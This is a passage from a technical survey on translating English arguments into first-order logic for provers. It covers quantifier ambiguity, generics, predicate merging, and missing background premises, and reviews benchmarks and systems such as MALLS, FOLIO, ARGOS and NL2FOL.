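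Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested translations of whole proofs, using another language model to judge whether they were faithful. Gemini 3.1 Pro got between 17% and 23% right on competition problems, depending on the style of the text. ProofBridge, a specialised system, scored four percentage points higher than Gemini on the original wording but lower on all four paraphrases, so a ranking based on one wording can be misleading.

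They also changed the meaning of a proof to see whether the translation changed with it, and it usually didn't. When they altered a number in a competition proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in 96% of the cases where the judge could tell which number it had used. This is worse than instability for anyone looking for mistakes in an argument, because the translator silently corrects the mistake before the argument is checked.

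Lean can catch some of this drift because its mathematical library already has a fixed name for most concepts. When a paraphrase led OpenAI's o1 to write SimpleGroup instead of IsSimpleGroup, Lean rejected the code because the name SimpleGroup doesn't exist. A typical first-order pipeline would have accepted the new predicate. Such a pipeline could reject stray symbols in the same way if its vocabulary were fixed in advance, as Brunello and colleagues suggest for collections of sentences that need consistent predicates.

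### Words that should not share a symbol

A translator that goes too far in avoiding drift will make the opposite mistake and merge concepts that are similar but distinct. *LGMT* (2026), which proposes a way of testing how reliably models reason, gives an example. "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car, but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not, because the vehicle might be a quad bike. If a translator used one predicate for both "car" and "vehicle", the prover would still return "true" for the conclusion that the speaker owns a car.

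Merging is more dangerous than drift because it can create a proof that the text doesn't support, or make consistent premises contradict each other. Unlike drift, it never breaks a proof. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a model that made this kind of mistake when reasoning in words. It linked premises about poodles, dogs and canines because the terms overlap, and inferred a contradiction that was irrelevant to the conclusion. In an argument about AI risk, giving "pursues goals" and "seeks power" the same predicate would remove the step from one to the other, which critics dispute.

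Whether two words mean the same also depends on the text. "Kind" and "nice" are near-synonyms in conversation, but ProofWriter uses them as two separate attributes with their own rules. MenTaL relies on the language model to make these judgements. Its rule for partial overlaps should prevent some bad merges, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the model merges concepts wrongly, and their dispersion score can't detect such errors. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) took a cautious approach with their program for checking translations. It treats "saw" and "see" as the same predicate but doesn't try to match synonyms.

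A translator can also connect two words without merging them, by keeping both Student and Pupil and adding the premise ∀x (Pupil(x) ↔ Student(x)). The prover can then complete the argument about Maria, and the proof lists the added premise, so a reader who thinks that pupils and students are different can reject that premise. For cars and vehicles, the translator would add only ∀x (Car(x) → Vehicle(x)), which lets the prover infer that a car is a vehicle but not the reverse.

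## Unstated quantifiers and sentences with several readings

Even with a fixed vocabulary, a translator has to make choices, because English often omits the quantifier. "Turtles have shells" contains neither "every" nor "some", but a formula needs ∀ or ∃. A sentence that states two quantifiers can leave open which one comes first in the formula. A translator who writes a single formula picks one reading, and a conclusion may follow from that reading but not from another.

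### One turtle or every turtle

"A turtle has a shell" is normally a claim about turtles in general, while "A turtle is in the garden" is about a single animal. The grammar is the same, so a translator has to choose between two patterns. For the first sentence, they are:

- ∀x (Turtle(x) → HasShell(x))
- ∃x (Turtle(x) ∧ HasShell(x))

Suppose the next premise is that Shelly is a turtle. The ∀ formula then entails that Shelly has a shell. The ∃ formula doesn't, since the turtle with a shell may be a different one. But the ∃ formula entails that at least one turtle exists, while the ∀ formula is true even in a world without turtles. Neither formula entails the other, so a cautious translator can't pick the weaker one.

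The word "a" can stand for both quantifiers in one sentence. If the vocabulary treats shells as objects, the usual reading of "A turtle has a shell" is ∀x (Turtle(x) → ∃y (Shell(y) ∧ Has(x, y))), where the first "a" means "every" and the second means "some".

Plural nouns without an article, which linguists call bare plurals, cause the same problem, though the rest of the sentence often helps resolve it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that a general claim requires a lasting property or a habit, such as "fly", so a passing situation, such as "are outside my tent", rules out the general reading.

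### Why neither "all" nor "some" fits "birds fly"

Even when a sentence is clearly general, ∀ may be wrong. Linguists call sentences like "birds fly" generics, and the number of members that fit does not determine whether speakers accept them. These examples are from Kirkpatrick and Sterken:

| Generic | Do speakers accept it? | Which members fit |
|---|---|---|
| Squares have four sides. | Yes | All |
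| Birds fly. | Yes | Most |
| Ducks lay eggs. | Yes | Only females |
| Pit bulls attack children. | Yes | Very few |
| Canadians are right-handed. | No | Most |

Most generics in real life, like "birds fly", are true of most members of the group they describe, according to *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024). But a generic doesn't specify how many members it is true of, as *Know your exceptions* (2024) notes.

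Translating "birds fly" as ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)) makes it too strong. *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022) points out that this formula implies that penguins fly. If the text also states that penguins are birds that don't fly, the formulas entail that there are no penguins. If it then says that Polly is a penguin, the premises contradict each other, and a sensible paragraph about birds becomes useless as a set of premises.

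Translating "Birds fly" as ∃x (Bird(x) ∧ Flies(x)) is too weak, because one flying bird is enough to make it true. The same translation would make "Canadians are left-handed" true. Reading the sentence as "Most birds fly" doesn't work either, as the last row of the table shows, and first-order logic cannot express "most".

Many linguists therefore use a separate operator, Gen, which is neither ∀ nor ∃. Kirkpatrick and Sterken write "A lion has a tail" as Gen[x](lion(x); ∃y [tail(y) ∧ has(x, y)]), which roughly means that if something is a lion, then typically it has a tail. Conclusions drawn from Gen are provisional. Someone may infer from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, then withdraw this conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. First-order logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

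A translator who has to use first-order logic can mention the exceptions explicitly:

∀x ((Bird(x) ∧ ¬Exception(x)) → Flies(x))

Here Exception(x) means that x is an exception to the rule that birds fly. The prover now needs the added premise ¬Exception(tweety) to conclude that Tweety flies. This makes the proof longer, but a reader can see the assumption and reject it. Penguins no longer cause a contradiction, because the formulas entail that they are exceptions.

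### One exam or many

"Every student passed some exam" states both of its quantifiers but not their order. The two readings are:

- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
- ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x, y)))

In the first reading, each student may have passed a different exam. In the second, all of them passed one particular exam. If Maria and Omar are students, only the second reading entails that they passed an exam in common. Linguists call this a difference in scope, the part of the sentence that a quantifier covers.

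Neither turtle formula entails the other, but here the second formula entails the first, because if all the students passed the same exam, then each of them passed some exam. A translator who isn't sure what a premise means can use the weaker formula, which may make a valid argument unprovable but won't make an invalid one provable. For a conclusion, the stronger formula is the cautious choice.

Word order is a poor guide to scope, and readers often rely on what they know about the world. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) gives the example "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment." Most readers take this to be about several states, but the language model tested took it to be about one. The paper concluded that such inferences were beyond language models, but a handful of prompts in 2023 is weak evidence for so broad a claim.

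Both standard readings of a safety requirement can be wrong. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) discusses a requirement about rovers and "a hazardous area". On one reading, every rover can guarantee never to enter some hazardous area, possibly a different one for each rover. On the other, there is a single hazardous area that they can all stay out of. A mission planner would presumably want every rover to stay out of every hazardous area, which neither reading requires.

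### How datasets and prompts fill the gap

Yang and colleagues gave the people who checked the MALLS test set written rules for quantifiers, as Brunello and colleagues report in their 2025 paper. Under these rules, checkers should expect ∀ for phrases like "Every A" and ∃ for phrases like "Some A". For sentences without such a phrase, the rule was that "using either ∀ or ∃ is fine".

The instructions allowed "A turtle has a shell and can swim" to be translated as ∃x (Turtle(x) ∧ Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)), which is true if a single turtle fits the description. They also treated some connectives as interchangeable, allowing → or ↔ in place of the first ∧. The version with → makes the beginner's mistake of pairing "some" with "if".

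Brunello and colleagues found universal quantifiers where existential ones belonged, and the reverse. The dataset translates "A child plays with a toy in a playground" as a universal formula, which would imply that a child asleep at home is playing in a playground. It uses ∃ for "Birds can fly, while fish can swim, and elephants can neither fly nor swim", although the sentence is about whole classes of animals.

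Vossel and colleagues discuss a similar case, "A pineapple is a fruit with spiky skin". The two formulas are:

- MALLS: ∃x (Pineapple(x) ∧ Fruit(x) ∧ SpikySkin(x))
- Their trained model: ∀x (Pineapple(x) → (Fruit(x) ∧ HasSpikySkin(x)))

The model's formula is better, even though MALLS was part of its training data. Vossel and colleagues credit the other part, the Willow dataset, where they say such sentences are translated correctly. They call this confusion common but don't count how often it occurs.

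Some systems use the prompt to tell the model which quantifier to choose. Putra and colleagues tell it to use "there exists" for words such as "some", "at least one" and "a". A model that followed this literally would turn "A turtle has a shell" into the claim that at least one turtle has a shell. Bare plurals match none of the listed words. If a sentence has several quantifiers, the prompt tells the model to remove the outermost, but doesn't explain how to identify it. It also tells the model to rephrase ambiguous sentences so that the next step can process them. The model therefore chooses a reading without anyone seeing the alternative.

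*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) instead uses a language model to compare the quantifiers in a formula with real-world facts, so that the formula doesn't claim, for example, that all animals are mammals. This is reasonable when the system itself supplied the claim, but risky when checking someone else's argument, because the system would replace an author's overgeneralisation with a more accurate premise than the one they wrote.

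*Learning Semantic Structure through First-Order-Logic Translation* (Chaturvedi and Asher, 2024) avoids the problem by testing simple sentences such as "there was a red car in front of a blue house". Both uses of "a" mean ∃ here, and the order of two ∃ quantifiers doesn't affect the meaning. Success on these sentences shows that a model can attach "red" to the car and "blue" to the house, but not that it can choose a quantifier.

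### How many sentences are ambiguous

In their 2026 audit of FOLIO and MALLS, Brunello and colleagues counted ambiguous sentences separately from wrong formulas. They call a sentence ambiguous if it has several defensible, non-equivalent formulas in a fixed vocabulary. By this definition, 49 of the 275 FOLIO items (17.8%), 51 of the 100 MALLS sentences and 18 of the 213 Grade Grinder homework sentences (8.4%) were ambiguous. The FOLIO figure is again per item, not per sentence.

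The audit describes six recurring types:

| Type | Example (some shortened) | Competing readings | Auditors' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" with a plural | Some pets are not mammals. | At least one pet, or at least two | At least one |
| "Either … or" | Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds. | A pet may be both, or may not | Not both |
| Lists of categories | Machine learning algorithms can be categorised as supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. | The categories may overlap, or may not | May overlap |
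| "If" in a definition | An organisation is non-profit if it has a charitable mission. | "If", or "if and only if" | "If" |
| "The" | The cube is red. | There is a red cube, or there is also only one cube | There is a red cube |
| "A" with a general property | A child has a mother. | Every child, or one particular child | Every child, when the sentence states a rule |

Only the last type involves an unstated quantifier, and the totals combine all six. So although half of MALLS is ambiguous, fewer than half of its sentences may lack a quantifier. Some of the other types matter less in practice. For example, few arguments depend on whether "some pets" means one pet or two, though many depend on whether "if" means "if and only if".

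The six types do not include scope ambiguity of the exam kind or generics with exceptions. The definition may also exclude many generics, because it requires at least two defensible formulas, and a sentence like "birds fly" arguably has none among the simple candidates.

What counts as defensible is also a matter of judgement. Before discussing their decisions, the two reviewers disagreed about whether 10.2% of FOLIO items and 13% of MALLS sentences were ambiguous. They disagreed on about 28 FOLIO items and finally marked 49 as ambiguous, so two other reviewers could easily have arrived at a different total.

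### How models choose a reading

Nobody seems to have measured how often language models write the wrong quantifier when a sentence states none. Several closely related studies either group this mistake with others or don't have models write formulas.

In *Strategies for Improving NL-to-FOL Translation with LLMs*, Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2024) sorted translation errors by hand and gave "incorrect quantifier" its own class, defined as using ∃ where ∀ is needed. The opposite mistake doesn't count. In one of their examples, the model translated "All rabbits have fur" as ∃x (Rabbit(x) → Have(x, fur)), even though the English sentence contains "all".

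Their totals don't separate quantifier errors from other errors of meaning. When Meta's LLaMA-2 70B translated 203 FOLIO problems, 19 failed with a syntax error and 113 ran but gave the wrong answer. Those 113 include wrong predicates and mismatched synonyms as well as wrong quantifiers. A follow-up by Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026), *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, classifies only syntax errors, so it counts a missing quantifier, which leaves a variable unbound, but not a wrong one. It also gives "Green people are blue" as a sentence that needs ∀, without mentioning that the English doesn't specify a quantifier.

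Kim and colleagues list wrong quantifier and wrong scope as separate error types. Writing (∀x P) → Q instead of ∀x (P → Q) is a scope error. The first formula means "If everyone leaves, the alarm sounds", and the second means "If anyone leaves, the alarm sounds". Both formulas use ∀, so a count of swapped quantifiers would not include this error.

*FormalRx* (2026) includes 52,521 examples of errors in translations of mathematics, of which 7.3% weaken a quantifier and 5.6% strengthen one. But the researchers generated these examples to cover 28 types of error, so the percentages don't measure how often models make each mistake unprompted.

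*Categorical Syllogisms Revisited* (2024) found that models were much more accurate at recognising "some" than other quantifiers when they put sentences into standard form. They sometimes confused "some are not" with "some are".

Two studies look at how models interpret quantifiers without asking them to write formulas. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, used 30 sentences like "Every child climbed a tree" and 30 like "A child climbed every tree", in English and Chinese. They put each sentence after each of two short stories, one for each reading. For "Every child climbed a tree", one story had three children each climbing a different tree. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the sentence after each story, and took the reading whose story made the sentence more probable as the model's preferred one.

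For the English "every … a" sentences, all seven models preferred the reading with different trees, as people do, and the preference was statistically significant for six of them. For the "a … every" sentences, people prefer the reading in which one child climbed all the trees, but four models significantly preferred the reading in which different children may have climbed different trees. The other three showed no significant preference.

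In both kinds of sentence, the models tended towards the formula that starts with ∀, whichever quantifier came first in the sentence. If translators do the same, they will tend to choose the weaker formula, which is safe for premises but not for conclusions. These results are only weak evidence that they do, because the largest of the seven models had 7 billion parameters, several were versions of GPT-2 or BERT, and none of them wrote any logic.

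Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested whether 28 models, the newest from 2024, treat generics as universal claims. They asked three versions of the same question, with 20 examples of each:

| Premise and question | Right answer | Average share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute, and Chuck is a cat. Can we reasonably infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 80.5 |
| Cats are cute, and Chuck is a cat. Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | No | 25.1 |
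| All cats are cute, and Chuck is a cat. Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 74.8 |

In three quarters of cases, the models answered that the conclusion follows deductively from the generic, as it would if "cats" meant "all cats". They gave this answer about as often when the premise did contain "all". Kirkpatrick and Sterken mention that a model that tends to say "yes" to everything would produce similar numbers. But when they had models explain their reasoning, some explicitly treated exceptions as counterexamples to a generic.

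A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could take sentences whose context makes the quantifier clear, write one version of each that states it and another that omits it, and supply the same vocabulary for both. The difference in equivalence accuracy would measure the effect of omitting the quantifier.

### What makes a formula adequate

If a sentence has no single correct formula, a translator needs some other standard. The philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda proposed four criteria in *Criteria for Logical Formalization* (2013). They judge a formula mainly by the arguments in which the sentence can appear, as a premise or as a conclusion:

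- Reliability: if the formula makes an argument valid, competent speakers should find that argument correct.
- Ambitiousness: the more of the arguments that speakers find correct come out valid, the better the formula.
- Transparency: other things being equal, a formula that follows the grammar of the sentence more closely is better.
- Parsimony: other things being equal, a formula with fewer logical symbols is better.

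Neither simple formula for "birds fly" is reliable. The formula with ∀ makes "Birds fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins fly" valid, but speakers reject this argument. The formula with ∃ fails when the sentence is a conclusion, because it makes "This bird flies, so birds fly" valid.

The criteria can also conflict. In the example of students and exams, the predicate PassedSomeExam is more parsimonious because it gives a shorter formula, but separate predicates for exams and passing are more ambitious because they can support more arguments.

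On this account, formalising a sentence is partly interpretation. A translator can't determine the formula from the words alone and has to consider what speakers would infer from them. This is a problem for anyone using logic to check an argument, since the criteria rely on judgements about which arguments are correct. Someone who chose formulas to make the disputed argument valid would have assumed what they set out to check.

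A translator can sometimes choose between the two turtle formulas by considering a simpler argument, such as "Shelly is a turtle, so Shelly has a shell", and asking whether it sounds right. People who disagree about a longer argument will probably still agree about this one. If they don't, they disagree about what the premise means, and choosing a formula won't settle that.

### What an error rate means when two formulas are defensible

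If a sentence has two defensible readings, a model is marked wrong when it picks the reading that the reference formula doesn't express. Brunello and colleagues' corrected datasets flag such sentences but still provide only one formula for each.

In the published scores, Gemma 4 missed 14 sentences in the corrected MALLS set, 11 of which the auditors had marked as ambiguous. The table shows what accuracy would be if none of the misses on ambiguous sentences were defensible, and if all of them were.

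| Model and dataset | Misses | On ambiguous items | Accuracy if none were defensible (%) | Accuracy if all were defensible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, MALLS | 14 of 100 | 11 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MALLS | 32 of 100 | 15 | 68 | 83 |
| Gemma 4 31B, FOLIO | 71 of 275 | 32 | 74 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FOLIO | 106 of 275 | 36 | 61 | 75 |

The true figures lie in between, because a translation of an ambiguous sentence can also be plainly wrong. This is especially likely for FOLIO, where the translation of a story with one ambiguous sentence may contain a mistake in another sentence. Ambiguity could account for most of the stronger model's errors on MALLS but no more than about half of the weaker model's.

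A fairer benchmark would list every defensible formula and accept a match with any of them. That would measure whether a model can produce a reasonable translation. But a defensible formula may not be what the argument's author meant, and someone checking the argument who sees only that formula has no reason to suspect that the sentence has other readings.

A pipeline could instead translate each ambiguous sentence in every defensible way and run the prover on all the combinations. Five sentences with two readings each give 32 combinations, which is manageable, but twenty give more than a million. Where the readings are ordered by strength, as with the exam, a single proof of the strongest version of the conclusion from the weakest version of each premise shows that the argument is valid on every reading. If a conclusion follows on some readings but not others, comparing the combinations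 shows which sentences the author needs to clarify.

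## Background premises that arguments take for granted

An argument can fail in a prover because of a sentence that it doesn't contain. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, but a prover has only the formulas it receives. Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, take an example from a children's reading exercise. Part of it, lightly reworded, is:

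| English | First-order logic |
|---|---|
| The arctic fox is brown in summer. | Brown(fox, summer) |
| His coat turns white in winter. | TurnsWhite(fox, winter) |
| To decide: The coat turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. | Absorbs(white, sun) ∧ Warmer(coat) ∧ TurnsWhite(fox, winter) |

The prover answers "unknown" because no premise connects the colour white with sunlight. A person answers "false", knowing that white surfaces reflect light. The single extra premise ¬Absorbs(white, sun) would give the prover the same answer, since an "and" formula is false if any part of it is false. (The translation also drops the word "because", for which first-order logic has no symbol.)

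Nobody can write down in advance everything that people know about foxes, colours and sunlight. Cotnareanu and colleagues point out that it is often hard to predict which facts a proof will need until an attempt has failed.

The problem is older than large language models. Bos and Markert (2005), in *Recognising Textual Entailment with Logical Inference*, used logic to decide whether one short text follows from another. *A Logic-based Approach for Recognizing Textual Entailment Supported by Ontological Background Knowledge* (2013) adopts tests they proposed, which give a prover the text together with separate background knowledge. Even with this knowledge, a prover alone was usually not enough, because it missed too many of the conclusions people would draw.

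### How often a premise is missing

In their audit of FOLIO, Brunello and colleagues compared the dataset's answers with those Z3 derived from the original formulas. The two differed in 18% of cases, mostly because the formulas were wrong. For roughly four of the 202 conclusions (about 2%), the dataset's answer is right only if the reader assumes something the story doesn't state.

This low figure is weak evidence about ordinary arguments. FOLIO's stories were written as logic problems and their answers were checked with a prover, so the writers had a reason to state every premise that a proof needed. People who write contracts or newspaper columns don't have a prover checking their work.

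Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, found many more gaps in real non-disclosure agreements. They relabelled an existing dataset that pairs contract text with a statement and labels the statement as entailed, contradicted or neutral (neither). They applied strict logic, so a statement didn't count as entailed if it needed an unstated assumption. This changed 71 labels from "entailed" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradicted" to "neutral". These 89 changes are 22% of the pairs using the total in the paper's text (400), or 18% using the total in its table (500).

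In one example, the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. It doesn't follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose. In another, the contract covers information disclosed in any form. Wang and colleagues label the statement that this may include spoken information as neutral, because the contract doesn't say that speech is a form of disclosure. Many lawyers would probably think that too strict. The two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral, which suggests that even trained people often disagree about whether a premise is missing.

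### Adding common sense until a proof succeeds

Cotnareanu and colleagues built ARGOS, a system in which a language model supplies missing premises one at a time. It uses propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, so it first replaces each "for all" formula with one copy for every named thing in the problem. It then repeats these steps:

1. A solver tests whether the premises entail the claim or its negation. If they entail neither, the solver returns every simple fact that they do entail, such as TurnsWhite(fox, winter).
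2. The language model answers the question in words five times. If the answers agree strongly enough, ARGOS accepts the majority answer. The agreement it requires falls with each round.
3. If they don't, ARGOS picks one or two of the entailed facts and has the model complete a rule that begins "if these facts hold, then". It starts with facts that share a name with many others, since these are probably what the problem is about. The completion can introduce a new predicate.
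4. The model scores the rule from 0 to 1 for common sense, without seeing the problem, and then for relevance to the problem. ARGOS adds the first rule that scores above 0.3 on both and goes back to the solver.

If no rule passes, ARGOS gives the majority answer. The paper illustrates the method with a hypothetical run on the fox problem, using only the solver. Three rounds add three rules:

- TurnsWhite(fox, winter) → Reflects(fox, sun)
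- Reflects(fox, sun) → ¬Absorbs(fox, sun)
- (¬Absorbs(fox, sun) ∧ TurnsWhite(fox, winter)) → ¬Absorbs(white, sun)

The solver can now refute the claim. The last rule is weak reasoning because it draws a general conclusion about the colour white from one fox, which might fail to absorb sunlight for some other reason. The rule looks harmless because readers already believe its conclusion.

The experiments used three small open models because ARGOS needs the probabilities that a model assigns to "yes" and "no". Cotnareanu and colleagues removed premises from three logic datasets. They deleted random rules from ProntoQA and withheld the kinship rules from CLUTRR, a dataset about family relationships. For FOLIO, annotators replaced phrases so that the proof needed a linking rule. The other three datasets test reading comprehension or short inferences. The table shows percent accuracy on true-or-false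 questions. "Vote" means the majority of 20 answers in words.

| Dataset | Solver, nothing added | Llama 3 8B, vote | Llama 3 8B, ARGOS | Llama 3 70B, vote | Llama 3 70B, ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 43 | 71 | 81 | 77 | 80 |
| CLUTRR | 50 | 69 | 76 | 69 | 78 |
| ProntoQA | 50 | 95 | 97 | 93 | 97 |
| CosmosQA | 35 | 81 | 83 | 90 | 90 |
| e-SNLI | 49 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| QUAIL | 53 | 68 | 82 | 75 | 80 |

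Without added premises, the solver did no better than guessing. ARGOS clearly beat the vote on FOLIO, CLUTRR and QUAIL, although the FOLIO test has only 108 problems. The added rules did not always lead to a formal proof. When Cotnareanu and colleagues stopped the language model from answering in words, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 76% to 72% on CLUTRR and from 81% to 59% on FOLIO. Much of the benefit on FOLIO therefore came from the added rules serving as hints to the language model.

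On CLUTRR, the researchers could check the added rules against the full rules of kinship, and none of the additions changed a problem's correct answer. Common sense about other subjects is harder to check. A person reviewed 50 rules that ARGOS had proposed for FOLIO problems and found that the common-sense test had classified 76% of them correctly. For FOLIO, the test asks the model whether the rule seems contradictory, which is a low bar because a rule can avoid contradiction without being common sense. One example from the paper is that if Rina is a student, she likes coffee.

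Even the missing premises that the researchers created are not always true. In their example, they replaced "NBA player" with "pro basketball player" and intended the new phrase to imply the old one. The proof then needs the premise that every professional basketball player plays in the NBA, which is false because there are other leagues. A system that added this premise would still be marked correct.

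Common sense can also conflict with what a text states. ARGOS had trouble with a problem in which Fido is a Bengal tiger or a cat and the question is whether he is a husky. The model answers yes when asked without context whether Fido is a dog, because Fido is a typical dog's name.

ARGOS also never outputs "unknown". Every test question can be answered true or false with the right background knowledge, so the tests can't show whether ARGOS would leave a bad argument unproved.

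### Arguments with a premise left out

An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion, such as "The weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella." *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) describes a pipeline for such arguments.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes one, two or three short steps that lead from the stated premise to the claim. It also writes an unhelpful chain of steps that leads somewhere other than the claim. A separate parser turns each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, and ordinary code, rather than the language model, converts the graph into propositional logic. A solver then tests whether the premise and the added steps entail the claim.

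Since the sentences rarely use the same words, the pipeline also compares their parts with an embedding model and treats sufficiently similar parts as the same symbol. It can then infer "A tiger is moving" from "A tiger is walking in the cage", because "tiger walk" and "tiger move" have a similarity of 0.85. But this matching works in both directions, so the pipeline could also wrongly infer "A tiger is walking" from "A tiger is moving".

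Feng and Hunter tested the pipeline on two datasets that supply a good and a bad missing premise for each item. ARCT contains arguments from online debates. In one argument, the premise is that comments add a lot to an article, and the claim is that comment sections have not failed. αNLI contains pairs of events and possible explanations. The table shows the percentage of 250 items for which the pipeline found the claim entailed when the helpful premises were in place.

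| Added premises | αNLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 27.6 |
| The dataset's own premise | 52.0 | 29.2 |
| One generated step | 62.4 | 48.0 |
| Two generated steps | 66.0 | 49.6 |
| Three generated steps | 71.6 | 56.0 |

In the top row, with nothing added, the pipeline already found half of the αNLI claims entailed, although the premise alone should hardly ever entail the claim in this kind of dataset. Most of those entailments must have come from the loose matching of similar phrases. Human-written premises barely helped, while generated ones helped a lot, perhaps because the prompt called for steps "finishing with the claim". The prompt also included an instruction not to repeat the claim, but a last step close to the claim in meaning may be similar enough to count as the same symbol.

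The pipeline was not good at telling helpful chains from unhelpful ones. Its best F1 scores for entailment were 0.67 on αNLI and 0.58 on ARCT. F1 combines the share of "entailed" answers that are right with the share of entailed items found, so a program that always answered "entailed" would score 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed items.

Another weakness of the earlier pipeline is that it judges each candidate separately, so it can't choose between two candidates if both or neither make the claim follow. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (Feng and Bikakis, August 2026) addresses this with a successor, PWAL, which gives each candidate a score instead.

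PWAL represents the premises and the claim with separate symbols and uses an entailment classifier, a small language model, to propose links between them. Each link means that one part entails or contradicts another, and its weight reflects the classifier's confidence. The solver then computes the total weight of the links it must violate if the claim is true, and how much of the claim the links support. Because the links are uncertain, PWAL repeats this for 100 random selections of links, averages the results and picks the candidate whose claim conflicts less with the links.

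The table gives results on five tasks, in percent. A tie counts as half right in the accuracy scores, so guessing would score 50%. In the last column, the same classifier compares the plain sentences without any logic.

| Task | Missing part | Earlier pipeline, ties | Earlier pipeline, accuracy | PWAL, accuracy | Classifier alone, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | Premise | 86.7 | 50.8 | 54.3 | 70.0 |
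| CDED | Premise | 49.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| iDebate | Claim | 55.0 | 60.5 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| AAE2 | Claim | 62.0 | 49.9 | 55.9 | 70.6 |
| αNLI | Explanation | 55.8 | 38.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 |

PWAL nearly eliminates ties, but its accuracy is close to chance on ARCT and αNLI. The classifier alone was more accurate on every task, by 5 to 16 points. Feng and Bikakis defend PWAL on the grounds that it records the formulas and links behind each choice, but that record is not a proof. A better score means only that one candidate fits more smoothly than the other, and both may be bad.

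### Background rules can rescue a fallacy

A system that looks for bad arguments has to add enough background knowledge to prove the good ones without also proving the bad ones. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a pipeline called NL2FOL.

In one example from NL2FOL, someone meets a tall man who loves cheese and concludes that all tall people like cheese. NL2FOL separates the premise from the conclusion, then extracts the things mentioned and their properties, such as Tall, Love and Like. It then uses a model to check, for each pair of properties, whether one entails the other. If so, it adds a rule, such as ∀x (Love(x, cheese) → Like(x, cheese)). A solver then searches for a situation in which the premise and these rules are true but the conclusion is false. It finds one in which John and Jane are both tall but only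 John likes cheese, so NL2FOL classifies the argument as a fallacy.

The fallacies used to test NL2FOL came from quiz websites and from news articles about climate change. The valid arguments came from a dataset of image descriptions, for instance "Two dogs are fighting in a field. Consequently, the two dogs are outside." A solver needs the rule that anything in a field is outside to prove this argument. NL2FOL failed to add that rule and classified the argument as a fallacy.

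Lalwani and colleagues ran the system with and without background rules. These percentages follow from the accuracy and recall that they report:

| Test set | Background rules | Valid arguments accepted | Fallacies accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz websites | No | 20 | 12 |
| Quiz websites | Yes | 74 | 18 |
| Climate news | No | 20 | 6 |
| Climate news | Yes | 80 | 20 |

Without background rules, the system rejected four out of five valid arguments, so it was useless as a fallacy detector. Adding the rules corrected most of those mistakes but more than tripled the share of climate fallacies that passed as valid. Of 100 errors reviewed, 54 came from the background step, which either missed a rule or added a wrong one.

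The trade-off could be worse for real debates. The valid arguments in both test sets are simple descriptions of scenes, and they need rules like "fields are outdoors". A valid argument about climate policy would need more complicated premises. NL2FOL compares only two properties at a time, so it can't even find the rule that if someone sits on something and that thing is a park bench, the person is in a park.

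### Why validity is cheap

Any argument becomes valid if someone adds the right premise. If P stands for all the stated premises and C for the conclusion, adding P → C makes C follow in one step. Feng and Hunter complete the argument "Rain is forecast, so you should take an umbrella" this way, by adding the premise "If rain is forecast, you should take an umbrella." But "Rain is forecast, so you should sell your car" can be made valid in the same way. A prover can't distinguish the two repairs because they have the same logical form.

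Adding a premise can also make a fallacious argument valid. One of Lalwani and colleagues' examples is "Everyone should like coffee: 95% of teachers do!" The argument becomes valid with the added premise that everyone should like whatever 95% of teachers like. It is still a bad argument, but the problem is now a false premise rather than a faulty step.

The weakest premise that makes an argument valid is the conditional P → C, where P is the conjunction of the stated premises and C is the conclusion, because P and an added premise A together entail C exactly when A alone entails P → C. Adding only this conditional doesn't explain why the premises support the conclusion. Anyone who doubts that a forecast of rain is a reason to take an umbrella will doubt "if rain is forecast, you should take an umbrella" for the same reason.

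A more general premise is more informative. "Whenever rain is forecast, you should take an umbrella" applies to other cases, so a reader can test it, perhaps by thinking of someone who plans to stay indoors. But it is also stronger than the argument needs, and the author may never have believed it. The more a translator adds to clarify the reasoning, the greater the risk of attributing to the author a claim they would reject.

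Simple safeguards don't remove the problem. FoVer, the checking system described earlier, stops if the conclusion appears among the premises it has added. This check doesn't catch P → C, which isn't the conclusion and doesn't entail it without P. ARGOS's common-sense score is a better safeguard because it evaluates the premise rather than the proof. But the score is only one language model's estimate, and the model may have learned a common misconception.

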